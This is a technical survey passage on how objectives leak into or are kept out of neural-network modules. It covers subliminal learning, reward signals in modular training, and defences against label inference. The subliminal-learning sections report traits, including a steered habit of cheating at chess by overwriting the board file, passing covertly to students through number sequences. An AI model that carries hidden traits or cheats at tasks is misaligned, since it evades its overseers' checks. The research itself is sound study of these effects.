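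A student that starts with b = −2 instead has an auxiliary output of −2, which is 4.2 below the teacher's. To close the gap, it lowers w by 0.84, and its digit output falls to 0.16. The labels caused only 0.2 of the 4.2 gap, and the different starting weights caused the rest. The teacher's outputs are therefore informative only to a student that starts from the original network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) has a similar explanation for language models, in which teacher and student share accidental connections between concepts and unrelated outputs.

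Li, Ying and colleagues tested which parts of the digit network matter:

| What the student trains | Starting weights | Accuracy on digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 8.37 |
| All weights | same as teacher's | 75.16 |
| Encoder only | same as teacher's | 73.11 |
| Auxiliary output layer only | same as teacher's | 8.37 |
| All weights | different | 9.52 |

Nearly all the learning happens in the encoder. As in the earlier result on frozen weights, training only the student's auxiliary output layer changes none of the weights that its digit outputs depend on, so the two scores of 8.37% have to be identical.

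The theorem covers only one training step, and real students take thousands. Li, Ying and colleagues extend the argument to longer training by assuming that the influences of other examples behave like noise and average out, which they do not prove. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured what happens over many steps by repeating the digit experiment with three auxiliary outputs and 100 random starts. Accuracy averaged 55.3% but ranged from 26% to 76%. On 78% of training steps, the student's gradient pointed at least slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so each step helped very little, but the effect accumulated over training.

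When they removed that helpful component from each gradient, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, but the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This shows that the small alignment matters, but it probably exaggerates how much. They left the harmful component in place on the other 22% of steps, so the altered training stopped helping digit recognition and also worked against it. The method also needs labelled digits to find the component, so it is hard to use as a defence when nobody knows what trait to look for.

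### Different starting weights

In Cloud and colleagues' tests, training on numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model during training. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect occurs only when the model that writes the data and the model trained on it share a base model.

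That is stronger than the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough for the first step to help but not that it is necessary. In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions. They used small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. (They found that some published models meant to have different starting weights did not, and trained replacements.) For each pair they ran many students with different settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student had:

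| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance, so a shared start is not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate what a typical student gained. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

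Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number comes first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies and used them to draw numbers at random for new lists. Between copies of the same Pythia model, the new lists produced 40–92% as much transfer as the originals. In OLMo they produced only 5–36% as much, so more of that signal must lie in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

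Transfer was more consistent with a different kind of distillation, in which the student writes its own text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even where the text never mentions an animal. In a version of the method that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss removed almost all the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, though some remained between copies of the same model. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore come from an ordinary signal about bears that filtering the text cannot remove.

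*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why traits pass only weakly between different models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. Telling a teacher model that it loves cats shifts its internal vectors in a fairly consistent direction, and training a student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's vectors in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. The direction's side effects on numbers differ from model to model. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

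### Training settings and more complex traits

Whether a student picks up a trait also depends on how it trains. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., June 2026) reported that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, and that with adapters it was strongest at a middling rank (rank is the number of vector pairs in each adapter). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., November 2026) showed that the peak at a middling rank came from using one learning rate for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired the preference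 strongly.

The amount of data and the size of the adapter therefore matter, but the effect does not require an adapter. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with little freedom to change, or with a lot of varied data, cannot easily memorise the sequences and instead learns a simpler change that accounts for them all, such as a preference for cats. A developer who uses a small adapter to limit side effects could therefore strengthen this side effect.

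Nief and colleagues also found that a student's preference can depend on whether it is tested with the opening instruction used in training. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. Under an instruction that called it Qwen, it did so in only 0.9%, so a test using that instruction alone would have missed the preference.

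A fondness for wolves is easy to pass on because a one-line instruction can produce it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that are harder to produce. They taught a language model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task it could not have met before. A student model then trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists and answers to ordinary requests, with all digits filtered out. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions account for. The teacher scored 0.92, the student 0.38 and a simple linear formula fitted to the real data 0.27, so the student had learned some of the task but not much beyond what a linear formula captures.

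That student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens. Another student, trained only on the tokens the teacher chose, scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers. Choosing one token discards most of the information in the probabilities, which probably explains the difference. The model could already count letters in a phrase, though badly, and this skill was easier to pass on. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% when the student trained only on the teacher's written answers to unrelated requests.

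In their last experiment, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a disposition to cheat would pass from teacher to student. The teacher played chess against a program it could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers added a steering vector that made the teacher try to cheat in every game, then had it write number sequences. Students trained to match its probabilities on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. This comes closer to testing what a model tends to do than anything in split learning, but it covers only one game and an artificially induced habit. It does not show that a habit learned from a flawed reward would pass on as easily.

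The trait a student acquires may not be exactly the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to express related traits too, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss part of what changed.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier researchers traced most of the effect to the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and leaving those positions out of the loss mostly removed it. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used the same kind of omission to create a preference without a teacher. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers, estimated how training on each number would affect a model's stated favourite animal, and left some of the numbers out of the loss. A model trained on the rest became more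 likely to name the animal they had picked. Because the numbers were random, the objective entered only through the choice of which ones to leave out.

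## Rewards instead of labels

A label gives the correct answer for an input, whereas a reward is a score for the answer the model produced. The score may come from a test suite or a human rater, and neither supplies a gradient to send back through the network. Policy-gradient methods work without that gradient by sampling an answer from the model, then making that answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The same method can train a module whose own output is not scored.

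### Two modules and one reward

Suppose module A reads an input x and writes a message m, and module B reads the message and writes an answer y. The modules have separate weights, and only the answer earns a reward, R(x, y). A writes each message with probability π_A(m|x), and B writes each answer with probability π_B(y|m). The expected reward is

J = Σ_m π_A(m|x) · Q(m), with Q(m) = Σ_y π_B(y|m) R(x, y)

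Q(m) is the average reward that follows message m. It doesn't depend on A's weights, so the gradient of J with respect to those weights is Σ_m Q(m) ∇π_A(m|x). The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π_A equals π_A ∇log π_A. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the messages that A writes:

∇_A J = E[Q(m) ∇log π_A(m|x)] = E[R(x, y) ∇log π_A(m|x)]

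The two averages are equal because Q(m) is the average of R over B's answers. After each episode, the training program can therefore multiply the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of A's message and move A's weights a small step in the resulting direction. This doesn't require B's weights or a gradient through B, and the reward is never an input to A.

In the advertising example, A might read a viewing record and write "cyclist" or "gardener", and B might read that word and choose an advert. Suppose that one user buys whenever B shows the bicycle advert (a reward of 1) and never otherwise. B shows it 80% of the time after "cyclist" and 20% of the time after "gardener". A currently writes each word half the time, so the gradient of the log-probability with respect to A's logit for "cyclist" is 0.5 when A writes "cyclist" and −0.5 when it writes "gardener". The average update is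 in the direction

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15

A therefore becomes more likely to write "cyclist" for this user and for others with similar records. If B had learned the opposite meanings for the words, the result would be −0.15, and A would learn to call cyclists gardeners. If B ignored the message, the average would be zero. What A learns from the reward depends on how B uses the message, much as the direction of a cut-layer gradient depends on the head.

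A single episode can reinforce the wrong message. For example, if A writes "gardener" and B happens to show the bicycle advert anyway, the purchase makes "gardener" more likely. Such errors average out over many episodes, and programs reduce them by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. The result is called the advantage. A baseline that doesn't depend on the message leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇log π_A averages to zero.

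Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* that if any number of modules with separate weights each apply this rule to their own output, using the shared reward, the whole network follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, without backpropagation between modules. Each module treats the others as part of its environment. The proof also covers networks with loops and modules that run at different speeds.

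A's owner is in a stronger position than the platform in split learning, which doesn't know the head gradient. The factor that multiplies the advantage, ∇log π_A, depends only on A's weights, input and message, so anyone who runs A and receives its update for a single episode can divide the update by this factor to get the exact advantage. The owner can therefore easily learn the reward, even though A never receives it.

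The same formula applies to a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning is m, and the one difference is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Drori and colleagues found in November 2025 that penalizing a model's answers can also change the reasoning that comes before them.

### Gradients through a critic or a channel

The rule above gives A one number per episode. A program can send A more detail if it has a critic, or learned value function, which is a differentiable network that takes A's output and predicts the reward. The program calculates how the predicted reward would change with each number in A's output and passes those slopes back to A. The slopes can be wrong wherever the critic is wrong.

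*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of a game and practises inside it. Its actor, the network that picks moves, can learn by sampling moves or from value gradients passed back through the learned model. Which works better depends on the task. On 55 Atari games, relying on the passed-back gradients alone lowered the score on 44 games and raised it on 5. In simulated robot control, the passed-back gradients worked substantially better than sampling.

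Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made the same kind of comparison for messages between agents that share a reward. In one method, an agent chooses a message from a fixed list, just as it chooses an action, and no gradient passes between agents. In the other, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), agents exchange real numbers during training and gradients flow from the recipient back to the sender. Suppose the recipient estimates future reward as Q and trains with a squared error towards a target t, which is the reward it received plus its own estimate of what will follow. In the simplest case, the sender then receives

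g = 2(Q − t) ∇_m Q

This has the same form as the cut-layer gradient, (p − y) ∇h(z). Only t contains the new reward, and ∇_m Q describes how the recipient uses the message. A sender whose message has eight numbers receives eight slopes instead of one score, but most of the extra detail comes from the recipient's training on earlier rewards. Foerster and colleagues expect this richer signal to reduce the need for trial and error.

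After training, DIAL rounds each number in a message to 0 or 1. To prepare for this, it adds noise during training and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Small differences between messages then get lost, so the sender does better with large positive or negative numbers. Foerster and colleagues found that a noise level of 2 was essential for good performance.

In the original version, the network that writes messages also chooses actions, so it learns partly from its own agent's rewards. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) uses a separate network for each job. The team's reward directly trains only the action network, and gradients from that network train the communication networks of the agents that sent it messages. This puts a communication network in the same position as the platform's encoder. The separation suits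 tasks where agents only have to describe part of what they observe, but it may fail where they have to agree on a strategy.

### How many bits a reward carries

If a model succeeds with probability q, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Ten thousand episodes therefore supply at most 10,000 bits, or about 4,700 if the success rate stays at 10%.

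Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, connects this limit to the weights. A policy-gradient update is the advantage multiplied by S, the gradient of the log-probability of what the model sampled. Given the history of training so far, S depends on the model and its random choices but not on the reward function, so only the advantage can carry new information about that function:

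I(update; reward function | history) ≤ H(advantage)

The argument also applies to module A, because A's update is the same advantage multiplied by A's own gradient. After 10,000 pass-or-fail episodes, A's weights can contain at most 10,000 bits about the reward function, regardless of the model's size.

A pass/fail reward can carry at most one bit of information per episode, and it may carry far less. A model that never succeeds gets no information from its failures. In group-based methods, which subtract the average reward over several attempts at the same problem, every advantage is zero when all the attempts succeed or all fail. A score with 16 levels can carry up to four bits. These limits apply only to information about the reward function. If an episode includes search results, the updates may also carry information about the world. Thinking Machines notes that other algorithms could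 learn much more per episode, such as by training the agent to predict its observations.

A purchase label carries at most one bit too, so labels do not always carry more than rewards. The gap opens when there are many possible answers. The label of a handwritten digit is worth 3.3 bits. A model that guesses at random and learns only whether it was right gets 0.47 bits, because most guesses merely rule out one digit. For text the gap is much larger. Thinking Machines put the information in typical language-model training text at around one bit per token, so a written answer of 1,000 tokens can supply about 1,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail score for an answer of the same length supplies one at most. (The larger figure is what the model would need to memorise the text, which is more than it needs to learn the general pattern.)

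Thinking Machines then compared these amounts with the capacity of adapters. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest adapter, with one pair of vectors per matrix, has about 3 million weights, and earlier research suggests that networks can store about two bits per weight. In their policy-gradient runs, training this adapter worked as well as training all the weights. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

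The result is consistent with the bit count but doesn't confirm it, because a small adapter would also be enough if the task needed only a simple change to the model. The count shows how little information even a large run can get from its rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most 5.3 million bits if each reward was pass or fail. For comparison, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text.

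The change that reinforcement learning makes may fit in even less space. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method that aims to compress a trained model to a few kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits. The method trains a teacher with no limit on size, then trains a small student on the teacher's token-by-token feedback. It uses a teacher because training on sparse rewards directly often gives poor results when there are so few weights to adjust. The result of training can therefore fit in far fewer weights than were needed to find it.

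Some weights are also more useful to train than others. A language model's attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. When Thinking Machines put adapters only on the attention layers, the model learned less from rewards than it did with adapters only on the feed-forward layers. Adapting both kinds gave about the same result as adapting the feed-forward layers alone. Thinking Machines tentatively explains this using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input affects the model's output on other inputs. Layers with more weights usually contribute more to this effect, and most of the weights are in the feed-forward layers. The experiment shows which layers are useful to adapt, but not where reward information would end up if every weight could change.

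### Why a few bits can change behaviour greatly

Rewards supply few bits in policy gradient training, but the number of bits is a poor guide to how much the model changes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a common argument to the contrary, that rewards supply too few bits for reinforcement learning to do more than bring out behaviours the original model already has.

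Each bit can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so 20 bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a million. The strategies come from the model. S has one entry for every weight and depends on everything the model just wrote, while the advantage only sets how far the update moves along S and whether it moves forward or backward. One bit of reward can therefore adjust the probability of every step in a solution thousands of tokens long.

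Suppose a model uses a certain method in 1% of its attempts at a problem, and succeeds in those attempts and no others. If each success doubles the odds of using the method again, thirteen successes raise the odds from 1:99 to about 83:1, and the model then uses the method in almost 99% of attempts. This takes about 211 attempts on average. Each reward records only success or failure, so it carries at most one bit, and together the rewards supply at most about 211 bits. Yet the model has gone from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

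The common argument is right that no reward would have reinforced the method in this example if its probability had been zero at the start. But a long solution can still be new when each of its steps was already fairly likely, because training can make the steps more common one at a time until the whole sequence appears.

### Blocking reward gradients in a world model

The bit limit is an upper bound, and an encoder may need far less information from the reward. In DreamerV2, an encoder and a memory turn each game screen into a compact internal state. One predictor reconstructs the screen from that state and another predicts the reward, and both normally send gradients back to the encoder. The actor and critic also use the state, but their gradients don't flow back into it.

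Hafner and colleagues blocked the gradients from either the reward predictor or the screen predictor and trained the agent on 55 Atari games. They expressed each final score as a share of the human world record, capped at 1, and averaged these shares over the games. They counted a result within 5% of the full agent's as a tie.

| Training | Average score | Games better | Games worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
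| Full agent | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| Reward gradients blocked | 0.24 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Screen gradients blocked | 0.01 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

By learning to redraw the screen, the encoder thus learned nearly everything the agent needed. The mean score relative to a professional player did fall from 11.33 to 6.18 without reward gradients, although the median rose slightly. But a few games dominate that mean, and it fell about as much when Hafner and colleagues removed layer normalisation, which has nothing to do with rewards.

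Reconstructing the screen is a poor way to train an encoder when the important object is tiny. DreamerV2 did badly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the encoder got little training signal to represent the ball, which fills a single pixel. The agent also received reward gradients, but they evidently didn't make up for the problem.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, using DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks and this time blocking both reward and value gradients. Their learning curves show that performance again depended mostly on reconstructing the input, and that reward and value gradients helped further on some tasks.

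Both experiments manipulate the reward's influence directly, but they measure how well the agent plays, not what the encoder contains. Blocking the gradients doesn't remove all reward information from the encoder. The reward predictor still learns to predict the reward from the encoder's output, and many Atari games show the score on the screen. The reward also trains the actor, whose moves determine which screens the encoder learns from.

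*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) also closes this last route by using two actors. One explores using a reward the agent generates itself, and the other learns the task. During exploration, task rewards can train the task actor and a separate reward predictor, but their gradients don't update the world model or the exploring actor. When the agent later adapts to a task with a small amount of data, task rewards do update the world model.

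### Actors and critics

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that rewards can influence an encoder through the choice of data. Many agents have one encoder that feeds both an actor and a critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two can interfere, since features that predict reward well may be poor for choosing actions. Garcin and colleagues compared shared encoders with separate ones on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They then estimated how much information each encoder's output contained about several quantities. For PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, the changes relative to a shared encoder were:

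| Information about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action came between two screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row comes closest to measuring reward itself, because it uses the rewards the agent went on to collect. The other rows concern features of the task.

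The actor's 37% increase is surprising because a separate actor has no training objective for predicting reward, and the critic affects it only through the advantage. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Training with the advantage might make the actor's encoder extract more information about future reward, or the critic might steer the actor towards situations whose screens contain more of it. They measured what share of this information in the screens the actor's encoder extracted. That share did not change significantly, while the amount in the screens rose, which favours the second explanation, at least for PPO. When they applied an extra training objective only to the critic, it also left traces in the actor's encoder, and the screens had again changed.

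The percentages are uncertain because the estimator sometimes underestimated the information in the screens, so Garcin and colleagues had to cap the extracted share at 100%. The same weakness undermined the comparison of encoders and heads in split learning. The contrast between actor and critic is more reliable than any single percentage because it also appeared with two other algorithms.

Garcin and colleagues illustrate a plausible explanation with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns a higher reward for accepting good parts and rejecting defective ones than for making mistakes, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor's encoder needs only two outputs, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The critic, however, has to predict the total remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. An ideal actor's encoder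 can therefore discard almost all information about the amount of reward, even though it was trained using that reward.

It is hard to tell from such an encoder which outcome earned the reward. If the designers reversed the scoring and rewarded the agent for accepting defective parts, the actor would still need to tell good parts from bad. The encoder could produce the same two groups of outputs, and the actor would only have to swap its actions. To find out whether a feature that tracks reward also drives the agent's behaviour, researchers have to change the feature and watch what the agent does.

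### Vision encoders after reinforcement learning

Models that answer questions about images usually combine a vision encoder with a language model. The reward depends on the written answer, so the vision encoder learns only from gradients that come back through the language model. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested how such training changes the encoder in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 1,500 steps, either on example answers or with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. They then detached the vision encoder and trained a probe on its outputs.

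The encoder from the GRPO run reached 53.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, compared with 52.01% for the encoder trained on example answers. It also scored higher on a test of labelling the regions of an image (35.54 compared with 33.71). The whole model gained more on questions about charts and text in images (4.3 points) than on questions that depend mainly on knowledge (1.7 points).

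These results show that a reward on text can change a vision encoder, but they measure general visual features. The model was not rewarded for classifying ImageNet images, so a better score on that task doesn't show what the reward favoured.

Most of Song and colleagues' experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward score. With 20,000 such pairs, DPO gave encoders that scored about 1.8 to 2 points higher on ImageNet than encoders from ordinary training, which used only the preferred answers. The comparison is not quite even, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that adding negative examples to ordinary training would make it fairer. When two answers to a question about an image differ in one visible detail, the contrast between them points to that detail. Song and colleagues found that DPO's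 gradients were concentrated on the parts of an image relevant to the question, while those from ordinary training were more scattered.

The language model that the gradients passed through mattered more than the choice between the two methods. After DPO, a vision encoder trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than the same encoder trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Song and colleagues suggest that larger language models send back more informative gradients. The larger model had also been attached during an earlier stage of training on more than 3 million examples, so some of the gain probably predates DPO.

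## Keeping the objective out of a module

The advertiser wants the platform's encoder to predict purchases well, but doesn't want the platform's staff to find out who bought what. It can have both if the encoder learns from signals that its operator cannot read. A developer who wants to keep an objective out of a module needs training that doesn't teach the module that objective. Most defences against label inference only hide the labels from the operator, and one of them leaves the encoder exactly as it would have been without any protection.

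### Adding noise to gradients

The advertiser can add random noise to each cut-layer gradient before sending it. Li and colleagues use noise that averages to zero, so the expected value of the noisy gradient is the true gradient. Each training step becomes less accurate, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

Adding equal noise in every direction is wasteful. Each gradient in the skin-lesion network has 1,600 numbers, but the gradients of positive and negative examples lie close to a single line and point in opposite directions along it. Li and colleagues tried noise with a total variance 20 times the squared length of the largest gradient in the batch. Spread over 1,600 directions, this noise has a standard deviation along the line of only about 0.11 times the length of that gradient. The cosine score still had a leak AUC above 0.9 with even more noise.

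Their own method, Marvell, puts extra noise along the difference between the average positive gradient and the average negative one. Within a fixed noise budget, it makes the two classes of noisy gradients as hard to tell apart as possible. It measures how different they are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up in both directions. If this sum is at most ε (and ε is below 4), no way of scoring a single gradient can have a leak AUC above

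1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8

For ε = 0.04 the limit is 0.595.

Suppose all buyers have one gradient, all non-buyers have another, and the advertiser adds the same amount of Gaussian noise to both. The sum of the divergences is then (d/σ)², where d is the distance between the two gradients and σ is the noise's standard deviation along the line between them. If σ is five times d, then ε = 0.04 and the best possible attack has a leak AUC of 0.556, a little below the limit.

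On the skin-lesion images, adding noise with a variance of four times the squared gap brought the leak AUCs of the norm and cosine scores close to 0.5, both at the encoder's first layer and at the cut.

The limit applies to one gradient at a time, but the platform receives a new noisy gradient for each user on every pass through the data. Li and colleagues leave open whether the platform could combine them. In the simple example, with noise twice as large as the gap, the best attack on one gradient has a leak AUC of 0.64. If the true gradients stayed the same, averaging the noisy gradients from 16 passes would raise the AUC to 0.92. Real gradients change as the model learns, which makes averaging less effective.

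The noise also averages out as the encoder trains. The encoder's expected update at each step is the same as it would be without noise, so it can still learn which viewing records go with purchases. The platform could then add a new head to complete the model. Li and colleagues tested only attacks on gradients, so their results don't show how much a Marvell-trained encoder reveals.

### Splitting gradients between servers

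Zmushko and colleagues hide the gradient g without making the update less accurate. In their setting, a client fine-tunes adapters on a model that runs on someone else's server. For given inputs and weights, backpropagation is linear, so the update for the sum of two gradients is the sum of their separate updates. The client can therefore pick a random vector z, send g + z to one server and g − z to another, and average the two replies to get the update for g.

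The buyer in the first worked example had the gradient (−1, 0.5). With z = (30, −12), one server receives (29, −11.5) and the other (−31, 12.5). Neither vector alone reveals much about the purchase, but their average is the original gradient. When Zmushko and colleagues trained a classifier to predict labels from one server's noisy gradients, it fitted its training examples perfectly but was right at most 50.4% of the time on a balanced test set. The model itself had the same learning curve as in ordinary training.

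The scheme fails if the two servers share what they receive. With a single server, the client can still hide the labels because they affect the gradient only through p − y. It sends the head gradient for one example at a time, gets back the corresponding weight update, and multiplies that by p − y itself. This hides every label in the batch even from a server that knows the head, but it needs one backward pass per example. The server also needs the current adapter weights to run the model, and the difference between two successive versions can reveal the update. Zmushko and colleagues suggest switching servers between steps, using secure hardware, or adding noise to the weights.

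### Disguising the trained encoder

The adapters learn as much from private backpropagation as from ordinary training, so the encoder's outputs still separate into clusters by label. Zmushko and colleagues therefore add a second defence that acts on the outputs. The client trains two sets of adapters and mixes their outputs using secret random weights that add up to 1, such as 3.5 and −2.5. Only the mixture goes to the head. At each step the client also fits a linear classifier to each set's outputs and adjusts the adapters to make that classifier fail.

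For DeBERTa on MNLI, the three-way sentence task, the leak score fell from 91.5 to 37.4 (guessing would score about 33). Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.9%. In the other seven combinations of model and task, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points and the leak score ended between 40 and 75.

Outputs with a low leak score can still contain the label information. Zmushko and colleagues also tried a single set of adapters, which leaves nothing to mix. On film reviews, the leak score was 62.9, but the client's linear head classified 95.5% of reviews correctly from the same outputs that the server sees. The three attacks behind the leak score use no labelled examples. A server that had some could train its own head on these outputs. It could also do this with two sets of adapters, because the secret mixture is a linear function of both outputs and a linear classifier could learn it.

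VMask, by Tan and colleagues, hides the encoder's weights instead. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into random shares that reveal it only when added together. A weight of 5 might become 17 on one machine and −12 on another. The machines can add and multiply shared numbers without reassembling them, so the encoder trains much as usual, but the platform never holds all of the encoder in usable form.

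Sharing every layer would be slow, so the advertiser trains a copy of the platform's encoder on a small dataset, runs the model completion attack on the copy, and adds layers to the shared set until the attack's success falls below a chosen level. Tan and colleagues report that the attack then did no better than it does with a randomised encoder. The encoder has still learned the rule, but the platform cannot use it alone. The joint model's accuracy fell by at most 0.34% on average, and training a mid-sized language model took 1.8 times as long.

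### Randomising labels

The advertiser can also change the labels before they produce any gradients. *Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the real classes with a larger number of made-up ones. With six, for example, each buyer might get 1, 4 or 5 at random and each non-buyer 0, 2 or 3. To make a prediction, the advertiser adds up the probabilities within each group of three. The method also scales all gradients in a batch to the same length, which defeats the norm score. On Avazu, another advertising dataset, it lowered the AUC of four attacks by about 0.45.

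This makes the gradients harder to interpret, but the encoder still has the same rule to learn. Nothing in a buyer's viewing record predicts whether the buyer got 1, 4 or 5, so the only pattern that carries over to new users is the difference between buyers and non-buyers.

Label differential privacy limits what the encoder can learn about any one person, but the encoder can still easily learn the rule. If the advertiser flips labels at random with ε = 0.2, each label stays correct with probability 0.55. Among 1,000 similar users who all bought, about 550 would still be labeled as buyers, and the majority label would be right more than 99% of the time.

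Zmushko and colleagues tested a method of this kind on the film reviews, using nine made-up classes. All figures except ε are percentages:

| ε | DeBERTa, accuracy | DeBERTa, leak | Flan-T5, accuracy | Flan-T5, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7 | 55.3 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| 0.1 | 85.0 | 64.9 | 92.9 | 70.1 |
| 0.2 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| 0.3 | 93.7 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 97.6 |

At ε = 0 the randomised labels are pure noise. Accuracy is still well above 50%, so the head presumably had access to the real labels.

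At ε = 0.2 the guarantee is strict, since it limits the reconstruction advantage to about 10 percentage points. Yet the leak scores are above 95, because the encoder has learned to separate positive reviews from negative ones. Keeping DeBERTa's leak score down to 65 required ε = 0.1, which lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The same setting lowered Flan-T5's accuracy by about 3 points.

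### Stopping gradients

A developer can keep the labels from influencing the encoder's weights by putting a stop-gradient between the encoder and the head, which passes the encoder's outputs forward unchanged but sends back a gradient of zero. How much performance drops depends on how useful the encoder's outputs already are. In Zmushko and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-2 scored less than 3 points lower on film reviews without this gradient, while DeBERTa scored 43 points lower on MNLI.

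The encoder can still train on a local objective, a loss that does not use the labels or the reward. For example, the platform's encoder could learn to reconstruct viewing records. Similarly, DreamerV3 still learned from reconstructing its input when Hafner and colleagues blocked the reward gradients. The labels then affect the encoder only if someone uses them to choose its data or settings, or to decide when to stop training.

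Even so, the encoder's outputs may contain what the developer wanted to leave out. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from it. When an autoencoder was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, or only on 5 to 9, its codes captured enough general features of handwriting to rebuild the other digits accurately too.

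### Routing gradients by example

Gradient routing applies a stop-gradient selectively, so that different examples train different parts of a network. If a is a layer's output, the program replaces it with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where m is 1 for the numbers through which a gradient may pass and 0 for the others. The two terms always add up to a, so the network's predictions do not change. Only the updates do.

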